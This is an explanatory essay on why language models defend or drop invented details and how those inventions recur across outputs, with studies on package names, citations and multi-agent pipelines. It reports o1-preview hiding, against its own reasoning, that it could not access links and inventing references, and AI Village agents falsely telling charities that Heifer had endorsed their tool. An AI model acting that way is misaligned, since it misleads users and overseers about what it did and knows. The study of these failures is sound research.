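In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds use the game of twenty questions to raise doubts about whether the model is defending the detail. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, then asks it yes/no questions. After some answers, the person gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits.

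A human player normally chooses an object at the start and answers with it in mind. The chatbot had no need to. Each answer only had to be compatible with the ones before it, and several objects remained possible until the last reply named one. The consistency of the dialogue therefore does not show that a particular object lay behind it. (A reasoning model could write down an object in its hidden reasoning, but the choice would be lost if the software removed that reasoning before the next turn.)

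Like the Oxford group with its seed test, Shanahan and colleagues use regeneration to tell made-up answers from sincerely repeated outdated information. Made-up answers should vary each time, while outdated information should stay the same. Regenerating only the reply to "Is EXAMPLE-A correct?" would not test the number, because it is still in the context. But the supporting account might vary, with one reply crediting a hospital network and another a university. That would suggest that the model was defending the number without a consistent account of its source.

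A model may still contain some information about whether its claims are true. Ferrando and colleagues found internal components that distinguish known names from unknown ones, and in the prime-number experiment GPT-4 often rejected its own false claims in a separate session. A model could contain a weak signal that it has no record of a dataset and still confirm the number, if that signal has little effect on the reply.

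Deception would require the model to use such a signal to mislead. One of the closest reported cases involves o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* reports that OpenAI researchers asked it for a brownie recipe with online references. Its reasoning included the fact that it could not access web addresses, but it did not tell the user this and instead supplied plausible, invented links.

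That example is stronger evidence of deception than either *Mata* or the prime number, because the model wrote the relevant fact in its reasoning but omitted it from its answer. However, training that rewards complete answers could produce the same omission without any aim to mislead the user. There is no comparable record of reasoning for ChatGPT's answers to Schwartz. OpenAI hides o3's full reasoning from users, so transcripts of its answers cannot show whether it had noted that it never ran the code.

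### Models often give way, even when they are right

Models do not always defend their answers. In many experiments, challenging a model makes it much more likely to change its answer, even when the original answer was correct.

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model then answered the questions normally in a new session. When it got one right, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong option and asked again. They used 2,052 questions across 57 subjects and turned reasoning off. In one version they didn't say who had written the argument, and in the other they told the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session.

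| Model | Abandoned the right answer, anonymous argument | Abandoned the right answer, argument labelled as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Even the steadiest model gave up about one correct answer in six. The label increased the rate for every model, by 7.1 percentage points on average. This fits the finding that models give extra weight to their own answers, although here it led them to give up correct ones. A user who persuades a model that it previously gave a different number might therefore get it to drop EXAMPLE-A, or a genuine number.

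Kumaran and colleagues found the same mixture of stubbornness and excessive sensitivity within one model. They compared its changes in confidence with those of an ideal reasoner. If the model's initial confidence in its answer is p, and an adviser with accuracy a recommends the other option, the ideal confidence afterwards is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

Suppose the model's confidence in its first answer, p, is 0.8 and the adviser's accuracy, a, is 0.7. If the adviser disagrees, the model's confidence should ideally fall to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. In this example, a shift that large would lower its confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37, and it would switch answers.

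Advice from a source that is right only half the time should not affect a choice between two options. But when Gemma could not see its own answer, it usually changed that answer after such advice unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. When it could see its answer, the two biases partly cancelled out, so its judgement looked better than it would have with either bias alone. Its final confidence after contrary advice was still 0.086 too high on average.

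The tendency to give way persists in the models of late 2026. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models by adding a claim that supported a particular answer. The models followed false claims from sources other than the user too, and did so more often when the source seemed reliable. This makes their agreement harder to explain only as sycophancy, an excessive tendency to accommodate the user, as researchers often do. The models also deferred to the user about as much when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. That counts against the idea that they were seeking approval at that moment, though training on human approval could still have created the habit.

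In a comparison where half of the added claims were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Prompts that made the models defer less to users also made them respond less to reliable sources. A model that resists mistaken criticism may therefore also keep defending EXAMPLE-A when someone has good evidence against it.

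These experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions, where the model could switch to another option and often had some knowledge of the subject. They did not measure how often a model gives up a detail it has invented. In EXAMPLE-A, there is no correct dataset number, so when challenged, the model can only confirm the number it gave, invent another or withdraw the claim.

### Which questions bring a defence and which a retraction?

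The wording of a challenge affects the answer. In their review of earlier work, Nikeghbal and colleagues report that even "Are you sure?" can make models change many of their answers. That question offers no evidence, so the change may only reflect the implied disagreement. In their own experiment, longer arguments did not always make models more likely to abandon their answers. When the argument went from one sentence to ten, the rate of abandoned answers rose by about 10 points in two small Qwen models. In the three steadiest models it fell slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance.

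The apparent quality of the evidence has a more consistent effect. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose. A lookup tool's result was among the most influential kinds of evidence, and for most models a user's report of that result had nearly as much effect. This suggests that "I searched the repository and found no record of EXAMPLE-A" should make a model retract an invented number more often than "I don't think that's right". But it would also make the model more likely to retract a correct number if the user had searched in the wrong place.

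Questions that take the detail for granted may be the least likely to expose it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms related to it or a professor asked for academic papers about it. The models explicitly refuted the statement more often when asked directly. When asked indirectly, they raised some kind of objection in 65.3% of replies, and many replies mixed objection with agreement. In a study with 300 people, such ambiguous replies sometimes failed to correct the reader's mistake.

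Those errors came from the user, so the comparison with EXAMPLE-A is indirect, but it does suggest that "Does EXAMPLE-A exist?" is a better question than "How do I download EXAMPLE-A?" Lyn James's conversation with Gemini fits this. When she asked for help finding the will, Gemini only gave her more false reference numbers. But asking directly does not always work, since Schwartz did so and got a firm yes. Nor does asking about the process. Gemini withdrew its claim about the will when James asked how it had found the document, but o3 answered similar questions with more inventions.

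An instruction to be honest could also help. Anthropic tested honesty techniques on models that generate statements they believe to be false, and prompts that encourage honesty were among the most effective. Such a prompt can bring out information that a model is leaving out of its answers, but it can't supply information the model lacks, such as whether a particular dataset exists.

Neither reply, then, is strong evidence about the number. Suppose that half of the details a researcher questions are invented, and that the model withdraws 60% of those when challenged. Suppose it also withdraws 23.4% of the genuine ones, the rate at which GPT-5.1 gave up correct answers. A withdrawn detail would then be invented with a probability of

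0.6 / (0.6 + 0.234) ≈ 72%,

and a defended one with a probability of

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.766) ≈ 34%.

The 60% is an assumption, since these experiments did not measure it. If these figures are right, about a third of the details the model defended would still be false, and more than a quarter of those it withdrew would be real.

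## How does the same invented detail come to appear in separate outputs?

Suppose a colleague of the researcher asks for a similar report in a new session, and it also cites EXAMPLE-A. The two reports agree, which looks like confirmation. But an invented number could have reached the second report in three ways:

- **Carry-over:** notes, saved memory or a message passed it on.
- **Reinvention:** the model produced it again without access to the first report.
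- **Read-back:** somebody published the first report, and the model found it through a search or learned it in training.

Changing what the second session can read would help to tell these apart.

| | When the detail should disappear | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | When someone deletes it from the notes and messages | An earlier note or message contains it |
| Reinvention | Not reliably, since it can return with empty notes and no search | It is easy to guess from the request |
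| Read-back | When search is off and the model's training ended before publication | A published page contains it and is older than the second output |

### Notes and messages that carry an invention forward

In the AI Village, a long-running project, AI agents pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer and internet access, and talk in a group chat. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, describes how four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements. (The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.)

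For one of the goals, reducing global poverty, Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the agents emailed charities about it. Only Heifer International replied, and it turned the tool down in separate messages to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool, but falsely added that the charity had "validated" it.

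The claim grew as the agents repeated it. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, when in fact another agent, OpenAI's o3, had run the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Over dozens of emails, even Opus 4.1 came to write that Heifer was deploying it globally.

Opus 4.1's notes, which the software includes in every prompt, contained both Sonnet 4.5's claim and the charity's refusal, so having the correct information in context did not prevent the false claim. Tekofsky calls this "doublethink", but contradictory notes are weak evidence of contradictory beliefs. A simpler possible explanation is that the favourable note suited the text better, because promotional emails usually mention endorsements.

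A later batch of emails, in which the agents promoted a puzzle game, offers a rough comparison because no false claim was already circulating. Most of the agents stayed accurate for the first five to ten emails, then began to invent users, testimonials and engagement figures. Evidently, the agents make up endorsements without prompting from each other. Sonnet 4.5's message better explains why so many of them named the same charity.

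Carry-over can also turn a placeholder into a false detail. When o3 got stuck while creating a Twitter account, it proposed a made-up name and password. Tekofsky suspected that o3's memory would no longer show that they were made up after the software compressed it. o3 did lose track of placeholders far more than the other agents, according to Tekofsky, whose report gives no counts. If notes said "use EXAMPLE-A until we have the real number", for example, a summary could keep EXAMPLE-A but omit that it was temporary.

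*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes a similar problem in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had set up to play the video game Pokémon Blue. Every 100 turns, the software replaced the record of the model's actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it condensed the summaries again. The model also kept a list of goals. Google uses the term "context poisoning" for cases where false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. Undoing this could take a very long time, during which the model would pursue impossible or irrelevant goals.

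In one case, the model spent many hours trying to find tea for a thirsty guard. The guard wants tea in later remakes of the game, but the tea does not exist in the original, where the player buys a drink from a vending machine instead. The model had probably applied a fact about the remakes to the original. For a second run, the model was instructed to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew, and it avoided several errors of this kind. This suggests that the errors began in training and the model's notes then reinforced them, but nobody tested this by clearing the notes.

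A separate instance of Gemini reviewed the gameplay every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations. It read the same context as the player, and Google's report lists this reviewer among the causes of the fixations.

### Package names that models invent again

Programmers usually install packages of ready-made code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. The attack works best if the model keeps recommending the same name, so security researchers have measured how often that happens.

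Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package names the models recommended, 19.7% were not in the registries. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times, testing only Python and four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5. The middle two rows of the table are calculated from the published figure that 58% of the invented names reappeared more than once.

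| Times the invented name returned in ten repeats | Share of names |
|---|---|
| Never | 39% |
| Once | 3% |
| Two to nine times | 15% |
| Every time | 43% |

Some prompts must lead the model to one particular name almost every time, while others can produce many different names. A single probability shared by all names can't explain this pattern. If every name had a 92% chance of returning in each repeat, about 43% would return all ten times, since 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43. But 39% of the names never returned, and the chance of that for any given name would be 0.08¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 billion.

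A related test by Spracklen and colleagues supports this. They restricted the models to their more probable tokens, which should remove inventions that arise from unlikely draws. The rate of invented names rose slightly, so many of the invented names were apparently the models' first choice.

Some of the repetition might carry over from earlier output. One of the study's methods shows a model the code it has already written and asks which packages the code needs. If the repeated runs reused that code, the model still had part of its first output in context.

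Different models seemed to invent different package names. Of the distinct invented names, 81% each came from only one of the 16 models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same collection of prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Only 104 of the 2,282 distinct invented names, about 5%, came from all five models.

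Those 104 names, however, account for 2,699 of the 6,363 times the models mentioned an invented package, or about 42%. Counting distinct names therefore makes the models look more different than they would to a user, and the 81% figure may exaggerate the difference in the same way.

Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies produce the same nonexistent package name. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name, and the companies train their models on similar web pages. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. More than half of the shared names differ from a registered package's name by a single character. Neither explanation has been tested, and the first describes models repeating a misleading source rather than inventing a name.

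An earlier version of the study listed 127 names as shared inventions. Churilov rechecked them against the live registries in November 2026 and found that all five models had been right about 26 of them. Those 26 names came from correct code, in which a package's modules have a different name from the package itself.

### Why a name recurs more readily than a number

The chance that two runs match depends on how the model spreads its probability. Suppose it has to name the dataset in the heatwave report and builds a title in three steps. The request makes "Heatwave" very likely as the first word, at 0.9. "Hospital Admissions" then has a probability of 0.8, and so does "Dataset". The full title has a probability of

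0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58,

so two separate runs would both produce it about a third of the time (0.58² ≈ 0.33). Six equally likely digits would match only once in a million pairs. The topic of the report narrows down the title but says almost nothing about the digits.

Temperature complicates this. At temperature T, a token with an original probability pᵢ has a new probability of

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T),

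which favours the likeliest token more strongly as T falls. Suppose the model slightly prefers one digit in each position, with a probability of 0.19 against 0.09 for each of the others. At a temperature of 1, two runs give the same six digits about once in 600,000 pairs. At 0.2, they match about once in ten. At zero the software always takes the likeliest token, so the same prompt should yield the same false number every time. A match between two runs at a low temperature is therefore much weaker evidence than a match at a high one.

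### Wrong answers that never vary

Models can also give the same wrong answer to an ordinary factual question every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They take a model's answer at temperature zero, r₀, and sample 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong answer counts as self-consistent if

r₁ ≡ r₂ ≡ … ≡ r₁₅ ≡ r₀,

where ≡ means that two answers have the same meaning. This is a strict definition. A wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time would pass less than half the time, because 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

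Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. One possible reason is that larger models concentrate their probability on fewer answers, which could turn some varying errors into fixed ones. The researchers don't settle on a cause, but they mention common misconceptions in the training data as a possible one.

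These models date from 2024, but newer ones also repeat wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked models from late 2025 each question twice, the models repeated about a third to two-thirds of their wrong answers, depending on the model.

Tan and colleagues then tested four types of error detector. The table gives each detector's AUC for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The probe is a small classifier trained on the trivia questions to recognise errors from the model's internal activity.

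| Detector | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own true-or-false judgement | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe, with a second model added | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The decline for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition of self-consistent errors, because the researchers had selected errors that do not differ across samples. The other declines are more informative, particularly the probe's, because the probe does not compare samples. Self-consistent errors seem to resemble correct answers in the model's internal states as well as in its output.

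The last row is the researchers' proposed remedy, a cross-model probe. They noticed that models rarely share these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same one consistently. They therefore gave each answer to a second model, trained another probe on that model's internal activity, and combined the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) × (score from the original model) + λ × (score from the second model).

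They chose λ by trying values between 0 and 1 on separate data. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best value was 1, which gave the original model no weight. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the second model's greater knowledge rather than from the comparison. But second models with only 3 billion parameters also helped a little, raising the AUC from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845.

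The 9.6% figure and Churilov's 42% suggest different conclusions, but they measure different things. Tan and colleagues counted questions for one pair of models, while Churilov counted mentions, which gives more weight to names that are mentioned often. Package names also follow shared conventions that trivia answers may not.

### Inventions that someone publishes

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" to see whether chatbots would pick it up. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she mentioned it in blogs and in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. According to NDTV, the preprints stated that "this entire paper is made up" and named a university that does not exist.

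NDTV reports that within weeks Microsoft Copilot was describing bixonimania as an "intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000, and ChatGPT listed symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström found that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbot suggested bixonimania after ruling out more common conditions.

Three researchers in India then cited the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes the journal citation made the condition seem more credible to the chatbots. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that the journal later retracted their paper.

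A model is very unlikely to come up with the word "bixonimania" by itself, so its appearance in four companies' chatbots suggests a shared source. How the word reached them is less clear. Osmanovic Thunström emphasises training data, but a few weeks is a short time to train and release a model, so web search is the more likely explanation for the first answers. Repeating the questions with search turned off would have helped to settle this. Because a person invented the condition, the experiment covers only how chatbots come to repeat a published invention, not how models invent details themselves.

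The best evidence for inventions that probably did come from models is in scientific references, where the same non-existent reference recurs in different papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the audit of 111 million references, Zhao, Wang and colleagues found references that match no real publication but, according to Google Scholar, already appear in other papers. The share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they audited.

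The audit probably misses many of these cases. It counts a reference as valid if Google Scholar has consistent evidence that several papers cite a work with that title. A false reference that enough authors have repeated could therefore pass as real and be missing from the estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations.

Some invented details recur because they are carried over from one version of a document to the next. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the apparent hallucinations were still there. The preprint and journal copies of such a reference have the same origin.

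Authors also copy references from each other. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025. It confirmed 739 invalid citations in 604 papers and found errors spreading from paper to paper. Of the authors it surveyed, 41.5% admitted to pasting in ready-formatted references without checking them. People did this before chatbots existed, and some of the invalid citations probably date from then too.

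When an identical false title turns up in unrelated papers, copying is a better explanation than reinvention. Topaz and colleagues found that the models they tested rarely reproduced the fabrications already in print. Tracing any particular case would require dated copies of the papers and their reference lists. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues have shown that a model learned a false reference in training and then repeated it.

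People can make an invented package name real by registering it. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 invented package names, at least one of them with malware. A programmer who looks up one of those 25 names will then find a package.

### How much agreement should count

Bayes' rule gives the value of a second output that matches the first:

odds that the detail is real, after the match = odds before × P(match | real) / P(match | invented).

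If the detail was equally likely to be real or invented beforehand, and a real one would match 95% of the time, then the probability that a matching detail is real depends on how often an invented one would match. The results of Spracklen and colleagues imply that an invented package name returned in 46% to 57% of single repeats, depending on how the middle 15% were distributed.

| Where the second output got the detail | Chance that an invented detail matches | Probability that the detail is real after a match |
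|---|---|---|
| The first output's notes | 95% | 50% |
| The same published page | 95% | 50% |
| A fresh session, for a package name | 46–57% | 63–67% |
| A fresh session, for six arbitrary digits | 0.0001% | over 99.99% |

When outputs copy a detail from an earlier one, their agreement is no extra evidence that the detail is true, however many of them there are. The dozens of emails about Heifer all rested on one misreading of a refusal. A match on a package name is weak evidence that the package exists. Checking with a different company's model may add less than it seems to, since five models from four companies all produced the same 104 names of packages that do not exist.

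The last row is correct only if the second session could not have copied the number. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an invented EXAMPLE-A had already reached the colleague's notes or a web page that the model read. The probability that the number is real then falls to about 99%, because copying is thousands of times more likely than coincidence. If the chance of copying is 50%, the probability falls to about 67%, no higher than for a package name.

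## Why is a consistent invention harder to notice than a single slip?

Suppose the researcher's colleague proofreads the heatwave report without opening the repository. The colleague can find a wrong accession number only if two mentions of it disagree. A digit missing from one mention of a real number would conflict with the other three, but the invented EXAMPLE-A is the same in all four places.

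A consistent invention is easier to notice than a single slip if the reader looks the number up. The second row of the table covers a reader who picks one mention at random and searches the repository for it.

| | Invented number, identical in four places | Real number with a slip in one of four places |
|---|---|---|
| Reader compares the mentions | Finds no error | Finds the slip |
| Reader looks up one mention | Finds the error | Has a 25% chance of finding the slip |

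A consistent invention is therefore harder to notice only for readers who rely on the document itself. For them this is almost a matter of logic, although it assumes that people spot contradictions when a text contains them. (Automatic detectors that compare a model's answers have a similar blind spot for inventions that never vary.)

A stronger claim is that an invention is harder to notice when a report mentions it four times than when it mentions it once. Comparing mentions would not reveal the invention in either case, so repetition itself would have to make readers less suspicious, and the evidence for that is indirect.

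### Do readers notice contradictions?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Every question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional language model that was wrong half the time. Theta's answers included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

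Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put about half of the continent's population in Brazil. The figures for answers without an explanation are calculated from the published averages.

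| Theta's wrong answer came with | Participants who agreed with it | Participants who answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A consistent explanation | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| No explanation | about 73% | about 27% |
| A contradictory explanation | 69.7% | 30.3% |

Agreement was 13.6 points lower when the explanation contradicted the answer. But about seven in ten people still accepted the wrong answer, even though the contradiction was in a single short paragraph. Readers could easily miss more contradictions in a long report, where the conflicting numbers may be many pages apart.

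The researchers did not choose which explanations would contain contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. The contradictory explanations also gave both populations, so anyone who compared them could work out the correct answer. Two conflicting accession numbers, by contrast, would show only that at least one is wrong.

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) controlled whether the passages people read contradicted each other. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed each person one of 14 combinations of one, two or three AI-generated passages. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

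Contradictions lowered participants' ratings of the AI's ability by 0.16 standard deviations. They also raised scores on questions about the passages by 0.13 standard deviations, apparently because people read more carefully. Both effects are small, and the gain in comprehension was clear with two passages but not with three.

The effect on people's answers was larger. Among participants whose first answer differed from the one in the passages, 54 of 57 (95%) adopted the passages' answer when all the passages agreed. When one of three passages disagreed with the other two, 38 of 54 (70%) adopted the majority's answer.

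One participant said they were confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". The researchers had written the second Germany passage by having ChatGPT paraphrase the first and then editing the result, so the participant was counting the same evidence twice.

These results also offer a small test of the stronger claim that repetition makes an error harder to notice. Of the people who had first answered correctly, 3 of 3 switched to Germany after reading one wrong passage, 7 of 7 after two, and 8 of 9 after three. Everyone who read only one passage switched, so repetition could not raise the rate further, and the groups are tiny.

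Language models debating a question also do worse when all of them have received the same false fact than when only one has. In one test in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three copies of a model debated 114 ethics questions. Their accuracy was 87.7% without false information, 71.9% when one copy received a false fact and 55.3% when all three did. The further drop may come from the lack of disagreement, or simply from more copies having received the false fact.

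### Does repetition make a claim seem true?

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate the truth of statements in a second list that mixes those with new ones.

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies had exaggerated the effect. After correcting for this, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition made no difference.

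The usual explanation for why repeated claims seem truer is that people find them easier to process and, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* describes, take that ease as a sign of truth. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite experiments in which repetition made even statements that contradicted what people knew seem truer.

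Ye and colleagues discuss a second explanation, in which repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory. On this account, repetition adds credibility only when the repeated statements have the same meaning, so statements that connect the same ideas in conflicting ways should not gain credibility. A report that always attaches EXAMPLE-A to the same hospital admissions would meet that condition.

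It is unclear how much of this applies to accession numbers. The experiments asked people to judge whether trivia, headlines and similar claims were true, but someone reading a methods section rarely asks whether an accession number is true. The effect is more likely to apply to the invented supporting details, such as a statement that the dataset covers 50,000 admissions, because these are ordinary factual claims. Even there, an effect of this size would only make some readers slightly less doubtful.

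### Why people trust a consistent account

People also use consistency to judge witnesses. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* notes that both laypeople and professionals often treat inconsistencies as signs of lying. That habit has some basis. In an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher, which the paper cites, people recalled an event twice. Details that stayed the same were 95% accurate, while those that contradicted an earlier account were 49% accurate.

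But not every change is a bad sign, because an honest witness may easily remember something new or leave something out. Details that people mentioned only in the second account were 87% accurate, and those they mentioned only in the first were 93% accurate.

Consistency is much less useful for detecting lies when the speaker is trying to be consistent. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, reviewed 20 studies of lying in groups. Liars tended to agree on a story in advance, so their statements were often as consistent as truth-tellers' statements. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* describes earlier studies of individuals that found no difference in consistency between liars and truth-tellers across repeated interviews, presumably because the liars repeated what they had said before.

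The interviewers in that study made repetition harder by asking focused questions, some about minor details, telling participants to answer without delay, and not warning them of another interview. Under these conditions, the liars were less consistent than the truth-tellers.

When a witness recalls an event twice, both accounts draw on memory, so their agreement is some evidence that the memory is accurate. A liar who repeats a prepared story is drawing on the first telling instead. A model that writes EXAMPLE-A again is also drawing on its first mention, although it has no plan to deceive anyone. A reader who judges the report as if it came from an honest witness will therefore give its consistency too much weight.

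### How much evidence do repeated mentions provide?

Bayes' rule also applies to repeated mentions in one document, with a separate factor for each mention:

odds after n mentions = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

where

rₖ = P(mention k | detail is real, earlier mentions) / P(mention k | detail is invented, earlier mentions).

The phrase "earlier mentions" is what separates independent reports from copies. Take a detail that is equally likely to be real or invented, and reports that are three times as likely to appear if it is real. If five people each consult the repository separately and report the same number, every factor is 3. The odds become

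3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1,

or a probability of about 99.6%.

If four of the five reports are copies of the first, only the first report has a factor of 3. A copy is equally likely whether the original is right or wrong, so each copy has a factor of 1. The odds stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, however many copies there are.

Many real documents fall between these extremes. An author might look up the number again for the data statement but copy it everywhere else. The next table assumes that a report appears 90% of the time if the detail is real and 30% if it is invented, and that each later mention has a fixed chance of being a copy.

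| Chance that each later mention is a copy | Odds after five mentions | Probability that the detail is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 50% | 13.7 to 1 | 93% |
| 90% | 3.9 to 1 | 79% |
| 100% | 3 to 1 | 75% |

A report that a model writes in one session, without looking anything up, belongs in or near the bottom row, because the model copies invented numbers as accurately as real ones. Even the factor of 3 for the first mention may be too high.

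### What happens when the error changes form?

An invented figure can also lead to calculations and explanations that don't resemble the original error. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied this with a chain of four GPT-4o-mini agents. The Researcher extracted figures from company filings, the Analyst calculated growth rates and ratios, the Writer turned them into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the Reviewer checked it for internal consistency. Each agent saw only the text from the one before it.

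In one example, a false figure puts the aircraft maker Boeing's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses this figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%, and the Writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption. The Reviewer, which has no filings to compare the reasoning with, approves it.

Singh and Pawar inserted 346 false figures into the Researcher's output across 140 financial questions. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then tried to detect the errors at each stage, using GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims without any reference material and a simple program to compare the numbers with correct ones.

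| Text checked | GPT-4o | Number-matching program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 points, and more than half of the drop came at the first hand-off. A reader can compare "$71.2 billion" directly with a filing, but needs the figures for both years to check "costs rose 8.3%". Neither method flagged 82 of the errors (23.7%) in the final version.

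Some of those errors may have disappeared from the text. In a separate run with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, only 60.7% of the false figures were still in the final report. If the GPT-4o-mini agents dropped figures at the same rate, GPT-4o flagged about 84% of those that remained, a higher rate than at the start. This comparison is rough, because the two runs used different models and an error can survive in a new form, like the 8.3% rise. The falling detection rate therefore doesn't prove that each surviving error became harder to recognise.

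Singh and Pawar also tested four other models on the Researcher's figures. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All four found false percentages more often than false dollar amounts, because a large company's costs could plausibly be 13% higher than they are. Judging plausibility would help even less with EXAMPLE-A, because its digits are arbitrary.

### Checking at each hand-off

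The Gemini run compared three arrangements: no checks, a check of the final report, and checks at all three hand-offs. Both checking arrangements used the same number-matching method. The hand-off checks also marked false figures and added an instruction for the next agent to use the correct ones.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Check at each hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
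| Reports with no false figures left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Checking at each hand-off clearly helped. The comparison with the end check is somewhat unfair, because the end check could flag errors but not correct them, so it could hardly have changed the number of false figures in the report. Singh and Pawar conclude that when people verify matters more than whether they verify, but they did not test a final check followed by corrections.

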